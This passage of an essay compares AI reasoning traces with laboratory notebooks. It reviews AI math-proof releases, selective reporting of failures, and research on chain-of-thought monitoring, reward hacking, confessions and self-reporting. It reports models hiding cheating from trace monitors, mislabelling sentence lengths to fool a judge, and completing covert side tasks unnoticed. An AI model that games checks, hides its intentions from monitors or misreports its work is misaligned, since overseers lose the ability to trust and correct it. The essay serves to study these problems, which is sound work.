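Victor Wang, another of the mathematicians, thought the trace "likely indicates" that the model used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on towers of number fields. The proof file did not give proper credit for several closely related ideas. The trace seems to have preserved an influence that the proof left out, whereas in the experiments with planted hints, traces often left out an influence that the researchers knew about.

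The missing citations are a new kind of problem, according to Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard. Mathematicians expect one another to cite earlier work that influenced them, so when a human author doesn't cite a similar idea, colleagues assume the author didn't know about it and came up with the idea independently. They can't assume this about a model that has learned from most of the literature. Wood told Scientific American that a person who knew the earlier results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice.

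A trace doesn't fully solve this problem. A model can use a technique it learned in training without naming anyone, just as a mathematician can forget where an idea came from. If the model names a paper in its trace, that is fairly good evidence of influence, but papers it doesn't name may have influenced it too.

In an earlier case, from 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian magazine, the model had instead found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation". The solutions were correct, but the announcement mattered because it implied that the model had worked them out itself.

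### Thoughts and failures that nobody outside can see

Gowers was cautious about what the trace could show. The idea behind the hints was a measure of how hard a proof is to find. Suppose that an expert needs $k$ bits of hints and then time $t$ to work out the rest. Someone without the hints could try every possible sequence of $k$ bits, and there are $2^k$ of them, so the difficulty is something like

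$$2^k + t$$

Gowers guessed that the disproof needed fairly short hints, so this kind of problem might suit AI, while people could still be better at finding proofs that need longer hints. He thought people would keep this advantage only if models explore the possible hints much less efficiently than people do.

The trace showed no obvious sign of such inefficiency, but Gowers added that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step of the model's stated chain of thought. If a model rejects a hundred unwritten ideas for each one it writes down, its search will look far more efficient than it was. Li, Yang and colleagues found hints of such unwritten dead ends in much smaller models.

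Editing would also make the search look more selective, by about a factor of two if half of the failed ideas were removed from the trace. Readers of the published text can't distinguish between Gowers's two possibilities, hidden computation and an efficient search. Even the raw trace would remove only the uncertainty that comes from editing.

Wood cautioned that the result does not show how often AI systems have announced a proof and been wrong, and that without this information people can easily misjudge what the systems can do. OpenAI said it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but it did not give the size of the collection or the number of failures in its announcement. It did publish a chart of how often its model solves this particular problem. According to Understanding AI, the success rate was only about half even with the largest token budget.

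So "one shot" describes how the model wrote the proof, but another run might not have produced one. If half of all runs succeed, two runs would give at least one proof 75 percent of the time, and four runs would do so 94 percent of the time. People may also choose among finished attempts. For some of the ten earlier research problems described in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), people picked the best of a few attempts.

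The companion paper records some human dead ends that would otherwise have remained private. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields. He considered letting their degree increase, but found the idea "very scary" because such calculations take a long time and often fail. Sawin explains that the approach looks unpromising because replacing the Gaussian integers with numbers from any single larger field, then adding more and more points, gives exactly Erdős's bound. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a sequence of fields would do better.

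Mathematicians don't normally publish approaches they gave up on after a few days. In this case, the abandoned attempts help explain why the problem stayed open for 80 years. They became public only because a model succeeded where the mathematicians had given up.

### Ten histories written afterwards

Around 1 August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten more problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of a model called Astra found the arguments, and people wrote them up with its help. Astra then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

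A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't show how anyone thought of it. To provide that history, OpenAI released what it called a model's "narration of its thinking process" for each solution. Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, describes this as a document in which a language model uses unpublished reasoning traces to reconstruct how each proof came together.

These narrations resemble Krebs's 1973 article about the urea cycle more than Henseleit's notebook, because they were written after the outcome was known. They should be more reliable than the "ideation notebooks" in *Sparks of Science*, since the model writing the narrations had the traces, while the model writing the notebooks had only the published paper. But Peng and colleagues found that a known answer influences what a model writes even when it is instructed to leave the answer out. The same could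 easily happen here, making the successful idea look more inevitable than it was at the time.

A narration might also omit the details that were useful in May. The remark about "nuisances" in 2-towers explains an unnecessary choice. A model asked for a clear account of how the proof came together would have little reason to include it, and readers who can't see the traces wouldn't know it was missing.

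The release contained nothing about unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of one of its commercial models. Willison took this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results.

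The rumour is weak evidence, but it shows how much the missing number could matter. Ten successes out of 500 would be a 2 percent success rate. If each failure used as many tokens as each success, the whole search would have cost about $100,000, fifty times the published figure.

### Results on 372 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger set. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. In one 199-page paper, the model proves a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on the centre line of a strip. The paper proves that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip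 on either side, and a Lean proof confirms this result.

This time OpenAI said how many problems the model attempted, about 4,000, so it produced results on about 9 percent of them and complete solutions to about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent. Success rates depend heavily on which problems are counted, so a reader who knew only the earlier figure would have expected the model to do far better on the larger collection than it did.

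The record of the reasoning was much thinner. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, or one for every 37 problems. OpenAI released the prompts for only those ten. Leech and colleagues object to calling these texts "reasoning traces" because they are compressed summaries of the model's attempts. The objection is fair, since someone who reads a summary labeled as a trace may assume that the model never went down a dead end that the summary omits.

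| Release in 2026 | Results | Problems attempted | Public record of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1 problem | A collection of Erdős problems, size not given | One edited trace, probably 125 pages |
| August | 10 problems | Not given | A narration for each |
| October | 372 problems | About 4,000 | Compressed summaries for 10 |

Between May and October, OpenAI disclosed more about failures and less about how the typical result came about. Readers can estimate the model's capability from a count of failed problems without seeing any traces. But only a trace could help a mathematician understand why the model chose one method over another, and for 362 of the October problems there isn't even a summary of one.

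OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service. That average presumably leaves out the computing used on the more than 3,600 unsuccessful problems. Leech and colleagues report that the work on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the average would be a poor guide to how much computing the most celebrated theorem in the collection took.

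By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. They found these changes in a revision history that OpenAI keeps with the papers. In this one respect the release resembles a good notebook more than most journals do, because readers can see that a proof was once there and was later withdrawn.

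Human mathematicians also leave dead ends out of their papers, but they have other ways of passing them on. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, describes some of these ways. Mathematicians who write an important paper are supposed to understand its argument and take responsibility for it. They travel to other universities to explain the work and answer questions, such as why they used 3-towers.

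Nobody can ask that question about one of the October papers in the same way. People at OpenAI can answer questions about the editing, but the model did the mathematics, and outsiders had no access to it when the papers came out. The advisory group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the rest of the scientific community cannot use. OpenAI says that it consulted the group about the release and is working towards making the model available. Until then, outsiders have to rely more on the written record than they would for a human proof. Holmes, by contrast, could fill some of the gaps in Henseleit's notebook by talking to Krebs over five years.

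### Experiments and everyday tasks

Readers can check a proof without knowing where it came from. They can't check an experiment this way if its author ran it several times and reported the best result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines this problem in AI systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. It tests for four faults: choosing unsuitable tests, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and selecting results after seeing them.

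They found several of these faults in two openly available systems. The faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, but reviewers who also had the systems' logs and code could detect them far more effectively. Millikan's 1913 paper gives reason to expect this, since its readers could not have noticed that drops were missing.

The logs in such a study are better evidence than a reasoning trace alone, because they include the commands the system ran and the results, which the model did not write. If a system trains a program six times and reports the fourth run, the log contains all six runs, whatever the model wrote about them. Mathematics often has no equivalent record, because most of the work is the model's own text.

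Omissions can matter just as much in ordinary office tasks. Someone who asks a model to analyse five files and gets a confident report will assume that it covers all five. If one file was missing and the report leaves that out, the conclusions may be wrong, and the user has no reason to check the trace.

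## Who is a reasoning trace written for?

Scientists keep notebooks for themselves and write papers for others, so historians who know which kind of document they have can guess what is likely to be missing. Joule could leave his reasons out of his notebook because he was probably its only reader, while Kepler chose which failures to describe with other astronomers in mind.

A raw trace has several possible readers. The model takes the text as input each time it produces another token, much as Feynman did his physics on the page. A training program may score the text. A user may read it, and so may a monitor, usually a second model that looks for signs of misbehaviour. Asking which reader the trace is for sounds like asking what the model intends, which nobody knows how to settle. But developers can at least partly work out which of the text's effects were rewarded in training.

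### How rewards reach the trace

Suppose that training software gives each answer a score $S(A)$ and ignores the trace, as it mostly did for R1-Zero. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning then changes the model's weights, $\theta$, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,S(A)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(R \mid C) + \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(A \mid C, R)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts, and each $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make a piece of text more likely. The first is for the trace $R$ and the second is for the answer $A$. When an answer scores well, the update also makes everything in the trace before it more likely, including wrong turns and stray remarks. Over many attempts, training favors the kinds of text that tend to lead to good answers, whether or not a person could follow them.

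*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by more than 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, describes this as an opportunity. If nobody scores the trace, it may contain things that training penalises in answers, such as an intention to cheat. The researchers think this distinguishes reasoning models from older chat models that people prompted to think step by step. Those models' traces were under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output, so in that respect they were more like published papers.

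Training pressure is any reward or penalty that changes what a model writes in its trace. It makes a trace more like a paper when the score depends on how the trace reads, so that $S(A)$ becomes $S(R, A)$. For example, DeepSeek openly rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test on a smaller model, whose traces mixed languages more and more during training unless it received this reward. The reward kept the language consistent, with about the same performance in mathematics and slightly worse performance in coding. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that R1 learned partly from R1-Zero traces that human annotators had filtered and corrected. This editing therefore shaped some of the style of R1's traces, which many researchers have used as examples of raw machine reasoning.

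Pressure on the content of a trace is more worrying than pressure on its language. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues describe penalising a model when its trace revealed an intention to cheat. The model cheated less often, but when it still cheated, its traces mostly no longer showed it. A developer who looked only at the cleaner traces would have thought the problem was solved. Models seem much less able to change their traces on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that in 2026, 13 reasoning models followed instructions about the wording or style of their traces between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time.

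Pressure can also affect a trace that nobody scores. The same weights $\theta$ appear in both terms of the formula, so training a model to write inoffensive answers may make its traces inoffensive too. An inoffensive trace may also make an inoffensive answer more likely, and rewarding the answer then reinforces that kind of trace. Korbak and colleagues describe two slower ways this can happen. People who rate answers may see the traces and be swayed by them. Developers who find cheating by reading traces will also fix the training tasks and restart training, so over several rounds they may keep the models whose traces didn't look suspicious.

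Models can inherit a style too. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from earlier ones, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Young scientists learn the conventions of the scientific paper in much the same way, by reading papers.

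Anthropic does not normally train on the content of traces, but it found that a technical error had given the reward software access to them in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, all in computer use, office work and some science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how much difference the error made. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. Even a developer that intends not to train on traces may not know whether it has done so, and outsiders have less information than the developer.

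### Working memory and explanation

Korbak and colleagues still think traces are worth reading, because of how the network is built. During one run of the model, information passes only upwards from layer to layer. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. A calculation with too many successive steps for a single run therefore has to go through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. People can usually read this text because models learn to write from human language.

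This argument covers only tasks where a model needs to write. On easier tasks it may write out its reasoning anyway, but Korbak and colleagues think training could remove that tendency. Even on a hard task, the text might include the harmless part of the reasoning but not the incriminating part. They add that some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning, and that designers could build models that pass numbers from step to step instead of words. They still recommend monitoring traces alongside other safety methods, because monitoring already works fairly well. OpenAI's monitor caught far more cheating when it could read a model's trace as well as its actions.

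*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), released in the same month, is more sceptical. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the causes that matter. Traces often fail at least one of these tests. Barez and colleagues think this is partly because a network does many things at once, while a text has to present them in order. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise the eight times table and calculate, all at the same time. A trace that describes long division leaves out most of this.

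Their best-known example is weaker than it looks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with more exact arithmetic. When they asked how it had got the answer, it said it had carried the one. But it gave that description afterwards, in reply to a question, so the description is more like what Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers told the interviewer than like notes made during the work. The example shows that the model described its arithmetic wrongly, but not what a trace written before the answer would have contained.

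Barez and colleagues have better evidence about how people use traces. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought, they estimate that 244 treat the text as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 do so. Barez and colleagues accept that traces help experts check a model's steps and find mistakes. They also discuss the view that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even when the model reached it by copying similar cases. Reichenbach would have called this explanation a rational reconstruction, and it can be a good one. But the doctor would be wrong to expect the model to follow the textbook with an unusual patient.

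In reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defends some of the traces that omit a hint. On multi-step reasoning questions, many of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. In some models, more than half did. This evidence would be stronger if such measures had done better in the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

The two papers from July 2025, both co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues want traces to contain signs of trouble often enough for a monitor to be useful. Barez and colleagues want a trace to be called an explanation only if it gives the real reasons for an answer. A trace could easily meet the first standard without meeting the second. Historians are used to such records. Meselson's centrifuge log, for example, contains clear signs of an abandoned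 experiment, but neither he nor Holmes could fully explain what had happened that night.

### Do the words need to mean anything?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling a model's trace "reasoning" and prefer the term "intermediate tokens". They think these tokens help the model and need not mean anything to a person. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. Such an addition could be gibberish, like some of the strings that get models to break their rules.

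Their most striking evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search program solving it, and the path the program found. The group then trained other models on examples with the search records swapped, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different one. These models still found correct paths about as often, and in some cases more often. Accuracy dropped only when the training examples mixed correct records with swapped ones. This suggests that accuracy depended more on whether the records followed a consistent pattern than on whether they matched the mazes. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, concludes that traces can improve performance without having any meaning for the end user.

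Small models trained only on mazes may be a poor guide to large models trained on human writing. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, raises this objection to a different Arizona State study, whose tiny model shifted letters along the alphabet. The objection partly applies to the maze results too. But Kambhampati and colleagues also found that, for pretrained Llama and Qwen models, training on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than training on correct traces.

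The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved the problems just as well. If the exact tokens had worked as a meaningless but effective addition to the prompt, changing the wording should have hurt performance. This is one company's test of one model in one subject, but it used the kind of model people rely on, whereas the maze experiments mainly show that text can help without making sense.

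Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise DeepSeek for treating an "aha" in one of R1-Zero's traces as significant. A person may say "aha" because something has just changed in their mind. They argue that a model has no such internal state, and that its next run differs from the last only in having one more token to read. They are right that the model keeps no separate state of mind from one token to the next. But something in the computation made "aha" the likely next word. It could have been a newly detected mistake, though, as with "Wait, wait", we can't tell from the word alone.

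Their studies of human readers are harder to dispute. R1's long, meandering traces were the best material for training another model, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. Training on the traces that people found easiest to follow produced lower accuracy. Joule's columns of figures were similarly useful to him but would have been hard for a stranger to follow. In another of the group's studies, people saw answers they could not check for themselves, and those who also saw a trace or a summary of it trusted the answers more, whether they were right or wrong. Readers seem to take a trace as an argument written to convince them, and to find it convincing, even when nobody designed it for that purpose.

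Kambhampati and colleagues would rather have people check the answer than the trace. This works well for a mathematical proof, but it doesn't help much to explain why a model deleted a file. They make an exception for commands a model sends to other software, because those have to mean something outside the model.

Goedecke thinks arguing over whether models "really" reason is a waste of time unless someone compares them with people, who also rely on familiar templates, overthink easy problems and give up on hard ones. Historians have read laboratory notebooks without a definition of thought. Holmes, for example, needed to know when Henseleit wrote each entry and what it referred to, and researchers can ask much the same about a trace.

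### Accompanying a process and reporting on it

A more general objection comes from work on natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 to describe a model's activations in English. An autoencoder of this kind uses two modified copies of a model. The first turns activations into a description, and the second tries to recover the activations from that description. The first copy receives a higher reward the closer the match. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can let the second copy recover the activations and still be false.

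Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts: that an internal state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy of the model may need only the first part to find the right activations. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be wrong without affecting the score. They compare this to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up, but is no evidence of what he did on the night in question.

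Šekrst and Geld see the same mistake in how people read reasoning traces. Training rewards the answer and does not require the trace to describe the model's processing correctly. Learning to produce fluent text alongside a process does not make that text a report of the process. They accept that such text is a good source of hypotheses, but place it in Reichenbach's context of discovery until someone tests it independently.

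The comparison with traces is imperfect because an autoencoder's description comes after the computation and doesn't affect it, whereas a trace feeds back into the computation. If a model writes that 24 percent of 30 is 7.2 and uses the 7.2 in its next line, the sentence contributes to the computation whether or not it reports anything. The objection is much stronger against a sentence that gives the model's reasons, such as "I prefer option A because of the chemistry." Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction for people.

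### Where the notebook comparison breaks down

Krebs could remember things that Henseleit's notebook left out, and could tell Holmes that he was wrong about the ornithine. A model has no such memory of writing its trace, because using the model does not change its weights. If someone later shows it the trace and asks what a line meant, it has to interpret the text as any other reader would. Its interpretation may be good, but it can't settle a dispute the way an author's memory sometimes can.

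Researchers have one advantage over Holmes, which is that they can run the same model on the same prompt repeatedly and collect hundreds of traces, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with their questions about rivers and salt flats. Holmes could not rerun Krebs's 1931 research to see whether Krebs would try ornithine again.

A notebook is also one record among several. The films contradicted Meselson's story of three sharp bands. Psychologists likewise need a second record to catch a false report. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people photos of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Many people did not notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like genuine ones, and the researchers could tell that the explanations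 were false only because the original choice had been recorded.

Besides the trace, the only record of the reasoning inside a model is its activations. Researchers can recompute these from the text and the weights, so they are not a separate record of events. They are also just numbers, and anyone who uses a model to put them into words, such as an autoencoder, has a second text to verify.

Unwritten computation is a bigger problem for reasoning traces than for notebooks. People also have thoughts they don't write in their notebooks, as Feynman must have. But a model runs its whole network for every token, even for a word like "the", and what it computes may have little to do with that word. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview benefits to a limited extent when researchers replace its reasoning with a meaningless sequence such as "1 2 3", so the model evidently does some useful work while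 it processes the filler.

The filler helps much less than real reasoning does, because the model can use it only to do more things at once and can't build one written step on another. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. But because of this limit on filler, it still expects that a model did no sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a subject that doesn't appear legibly in its trace. A gap in a trace is therefore some evidence against a long hidden plan, which agrees with METR's results on hard clues.

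That inference depends on models being poor at keeping things out of their traces while they work. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave models a side task to complete without a monitor noticing. In runs with long traces, earlier models almost never succeeded, and Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time.

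## What would make a reasoning trace more like a notebook?

Good record-keeping depends on rules from regulators and journals as well as on a researcher's character, and some scientists do more than the rules require. A reasoning trace already meets some of these standards, because a model writes it in order and can't go back to erase anything. Developers could do more to meet the others, though every measure has a drawback.

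### How science secured its records

In the United States, good laboratory practice rules cover safety studies such as animal tests of a new drug. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) requires researchers to record data promptly and legibly in ink, to date each entry on the day they make it, and to sign or initial it. Anyone who changes an entry has to leave the original readable and give a reason. Millikan's correction to "Beauty Publish" roughly meets this standard.

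Similar rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) define raw data as the original records needed to reconstruct a study and evaluate its report, which can include the output of automated instruments. A later summary does not replace these records. In *1981 Questions Answers Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1981), the US drug regulator, the FDA, considered a case where an assistant fills in data sheets during an animal autopsy and a pathologist summarises them in a signed report. It counted both the sheets and the report as raw data.

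These rules preserve observations better than reasons. The University of Colorado also asks students to write down their impressions, such as whether the data looked unusual, and their plans for what to try next. It warns that this takes a lot of time and says most researchers feel they should be writing more.

Some scientists put their notebooks online as they work, a practice that the chemist Jean-Claude Bradley named open notebook science in 2006. Outsiders can then see the failures, and old entries are harder to rewrite unnoticed. But scientists who expect readers may tailor their entries to them.

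In a Registered Report, researchers commit to a prediction by sending a journal their hypothesis and methods before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

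If both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses and unpublished failures explained the whole difference, there would be 56 failures for every 44 successes, and only about 2 of those 56 would have been published in the ordinary literature. The real share of unpublished failures is probably lower, because authors may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, and in an ordinary paper they can turn a failure into a success by changing the analysis or the hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

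### Keeping the whole record

Software can date a raw trace as the model writes it. Any erasing happens later, when a company summarises or deletes the trace. By the FDA's reasoning, a company that publishes a summary should still keep the original.

Li and colleagues, whose AI judges accepted faulty security analyses, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation that users see. A summary may omit the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction in the raw trace, and it may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They want researchers to state which level they examined, and which links in their argument they tested and which they assumed. Stating the level would have helped readers of the published trace of the unit distance proof.

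A full record also includes the failed runs. The nearest equivalent of a Registered Report would be for a developer to publish, before the first run, a list of problems and the number of attempts it will make at each. The developer should also say why runs failed. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an August 2026 essay from an investor in AI companies, cites a review of 234 negative medical studies, only 30 percent of which discussed whether they had enough statistical power to find an effect. A model's failed run is similarly hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the idea was wrong, the time ran out or a tool broke.

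Claims about actions are the easiest to make checkable, because the software that carries out the actions keeps its own log. A developer can link each claim, such as "all the tests passed", to the matching line of the log, so that a reader can check it without trusting the trace.

Air Street Press describes a laboratory robot in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, using each result to choose the next ones. A log of that work can connect each of the robot's choices to its outcome, but it can't show why the robot was looking for better photocatalysts, because people had chosen the goal and the ten variables.

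Keeping reasoning traces raises a privacy problem. A trace about a medical question may include the patient's history and speculation about it, so a company that keeps traces stores more than the user typed. Publishing traces also lets competitors train their own models on them.

A company could avoid much of this by keeping the traces private and letting auditors read them. To prove later that it had not altered a trace, it could copy Lavoisier, who left a sealed note with the Academy. Today the company could publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character. If it released the trace years later, anyone could check it against the hash. A match would show that the trace existed in that form when the hash was published, but not that the trace was faithful.

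### Keeping rewards off the trace

Historians value notebooks partly because the people who kept them were not trying to persuade anyone. The equivalent for a trace is training that never scores its text. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* treats any score for the trace as a separate part of the total reward, and developers can set that part to zero. The indirect pressures that Korbak and colleagues described would remain.

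Developers also have to avoid scoring traces by mistake. OpenAI has a policy against scoring them, but *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company did so by accident. Using a new automated system, OpenAI found that traces had reached the graders, the models that score outputs in training, for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Before the disclosure, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. Even well-informed outsiders could not tell from the models' behaviour that something had gone wrong.

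OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern. Seeing the trace made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect.

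The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader marked it down for it. That would be 15 attempts per million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its score on a monitorability test that looks for other things. Whether so little pressure could have this effect depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. The reviewer added that the public evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

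### Training a model to name its influences

The experiments with planted hints showed that leaving the trace alone doesn't guarantee that a model will write down what influenced it. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to directly teach a small chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do so.

1. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, and picked out the cases in which it followed a cue without saying so.
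2. They took the model's reasoning on the same question without the cue. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, edited it as lightly as possible so that it switched to the wrong answer and named the cue as the reason.
3. They trained Llama on the edited text, using only two kinds of cue.
4. They then ran reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward, which paid the model for following seven kinds of cue, including five that were not in the earlier training.

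If $v$ is the share of cue-driven answers whose trace names the cue, and $c$ is the share of all answers that the cue drives, the share of undetected cases is

$$(1 - v)\,c$$

By the end, $c$ was at least 99 percent however the researchers had prepared the model, so only disclosure could make a difference. These are the averages for the five new cues:

| Preparation before the faulty reward | Traces that name the cue | Undetected cases |
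|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
| Training to name cues | 94% | 6% |

Before the faulty reward was introduced, training the model to ignore cues looked like the best method. It left 2.5 percent of cases undetected, compared with 6 percent for the model trained to name the cues. With the faulty reward, the model trained to ignore cues learned to follow them, and by then it had almost stopped mentioning them.

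The training text was like a notebook entry written after the fact, because Claude had added the admissions to reasoning that never involved the cue. The model might have learned to recite admissions unconnected to what influenced it. To test this, Turpin and colleagues averaged how often the model named a cue that influenced its answer and how often it left out a cue that didn't. A model that guesses would score 50 percent. This one scored 68 percent on the new cues before training with the faulty reward and reached 77 percent during it, so its admissions carried some information about what influenced it.

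The score then fell to 57 percent because the model came to name the cue nearly every time. These admissions were usually accurate, since the model also followed the cue nearly every time, but the habit would be useless where cues matter only occasionally. The admissions also became less informative, often omitting the answer the model would otherwise have given. On ordinary questions, the model sometimes wrote as if it had received a hint when there was none.

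The five new cues were fairly similar to the two used in training, and Llama could follow all of them without written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, teaching a model to discuss ways of cheating might lead it to find some it would otherwise have missed.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tried asking for the admission afterwards. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first answers and then writes a second text, the confession. There the model lists what a good answer had to do, states whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated successfully keeps that reward and can earn another by admitting that it cheated.

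A model could try to fool this judge as well. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to get a high score. If the judge would accept a false confession 50 percent of the time, honesty scores better as long as the judge accepts a true one more often than that. An admission that points to the fault is easy to check, whereas a judge of the original answer has to search for faults.

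They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" whatever their real length. Such tricks made the judge worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, and its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 percent. In its confession about the letter, the model wrote that it had not met the word counts.

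A confession is more like Meselson and Stahl's memoir, in which they admitted renumbering their experiments, than like a notebook. It shares some weaknesses with other retrospective reports. Models were less likely to confess when they had broken an instruction through confusion than when they had done so intentionally, just as people can't report a mistake they never noticed. A model that confesses right after answering can still draw on its earlier activations, including those that never became text, but Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this helps.

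They also gave confessions to a monitor that was looking for the influence of hints and biases. The monitor often did worse with a confession than with the trace, though in some tests the confession helped. This is partly because the format is fixed, so a model may answer every question on the list honestly and still leave out something the list doesn't cover. A confession would miss something like the remark about "nuisances" in the unit distance trace.

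Related methods train models to admit wrongdoing or mistakes when questioned. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) taught models to admit factual mistakes, and found that they then also admitted to hidden objectives. Questioning scored 0.98 with the training and 0 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms. The training conversations include false answers for the model to admit to, and Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the trained model made more mistakes of its own on similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this kind of problem by putting the honest reporting in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 agents to report their own covert misbehaviour, which cut undetected attacks from 56 to 6 percent.

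### Measuring whether a trace has improved

Researchers need a score to tell whether any of these methods works. One of the two main kinds corresponds to using a notebook to predict what its owner would do next, and the other to using it to find out about one particular influence.

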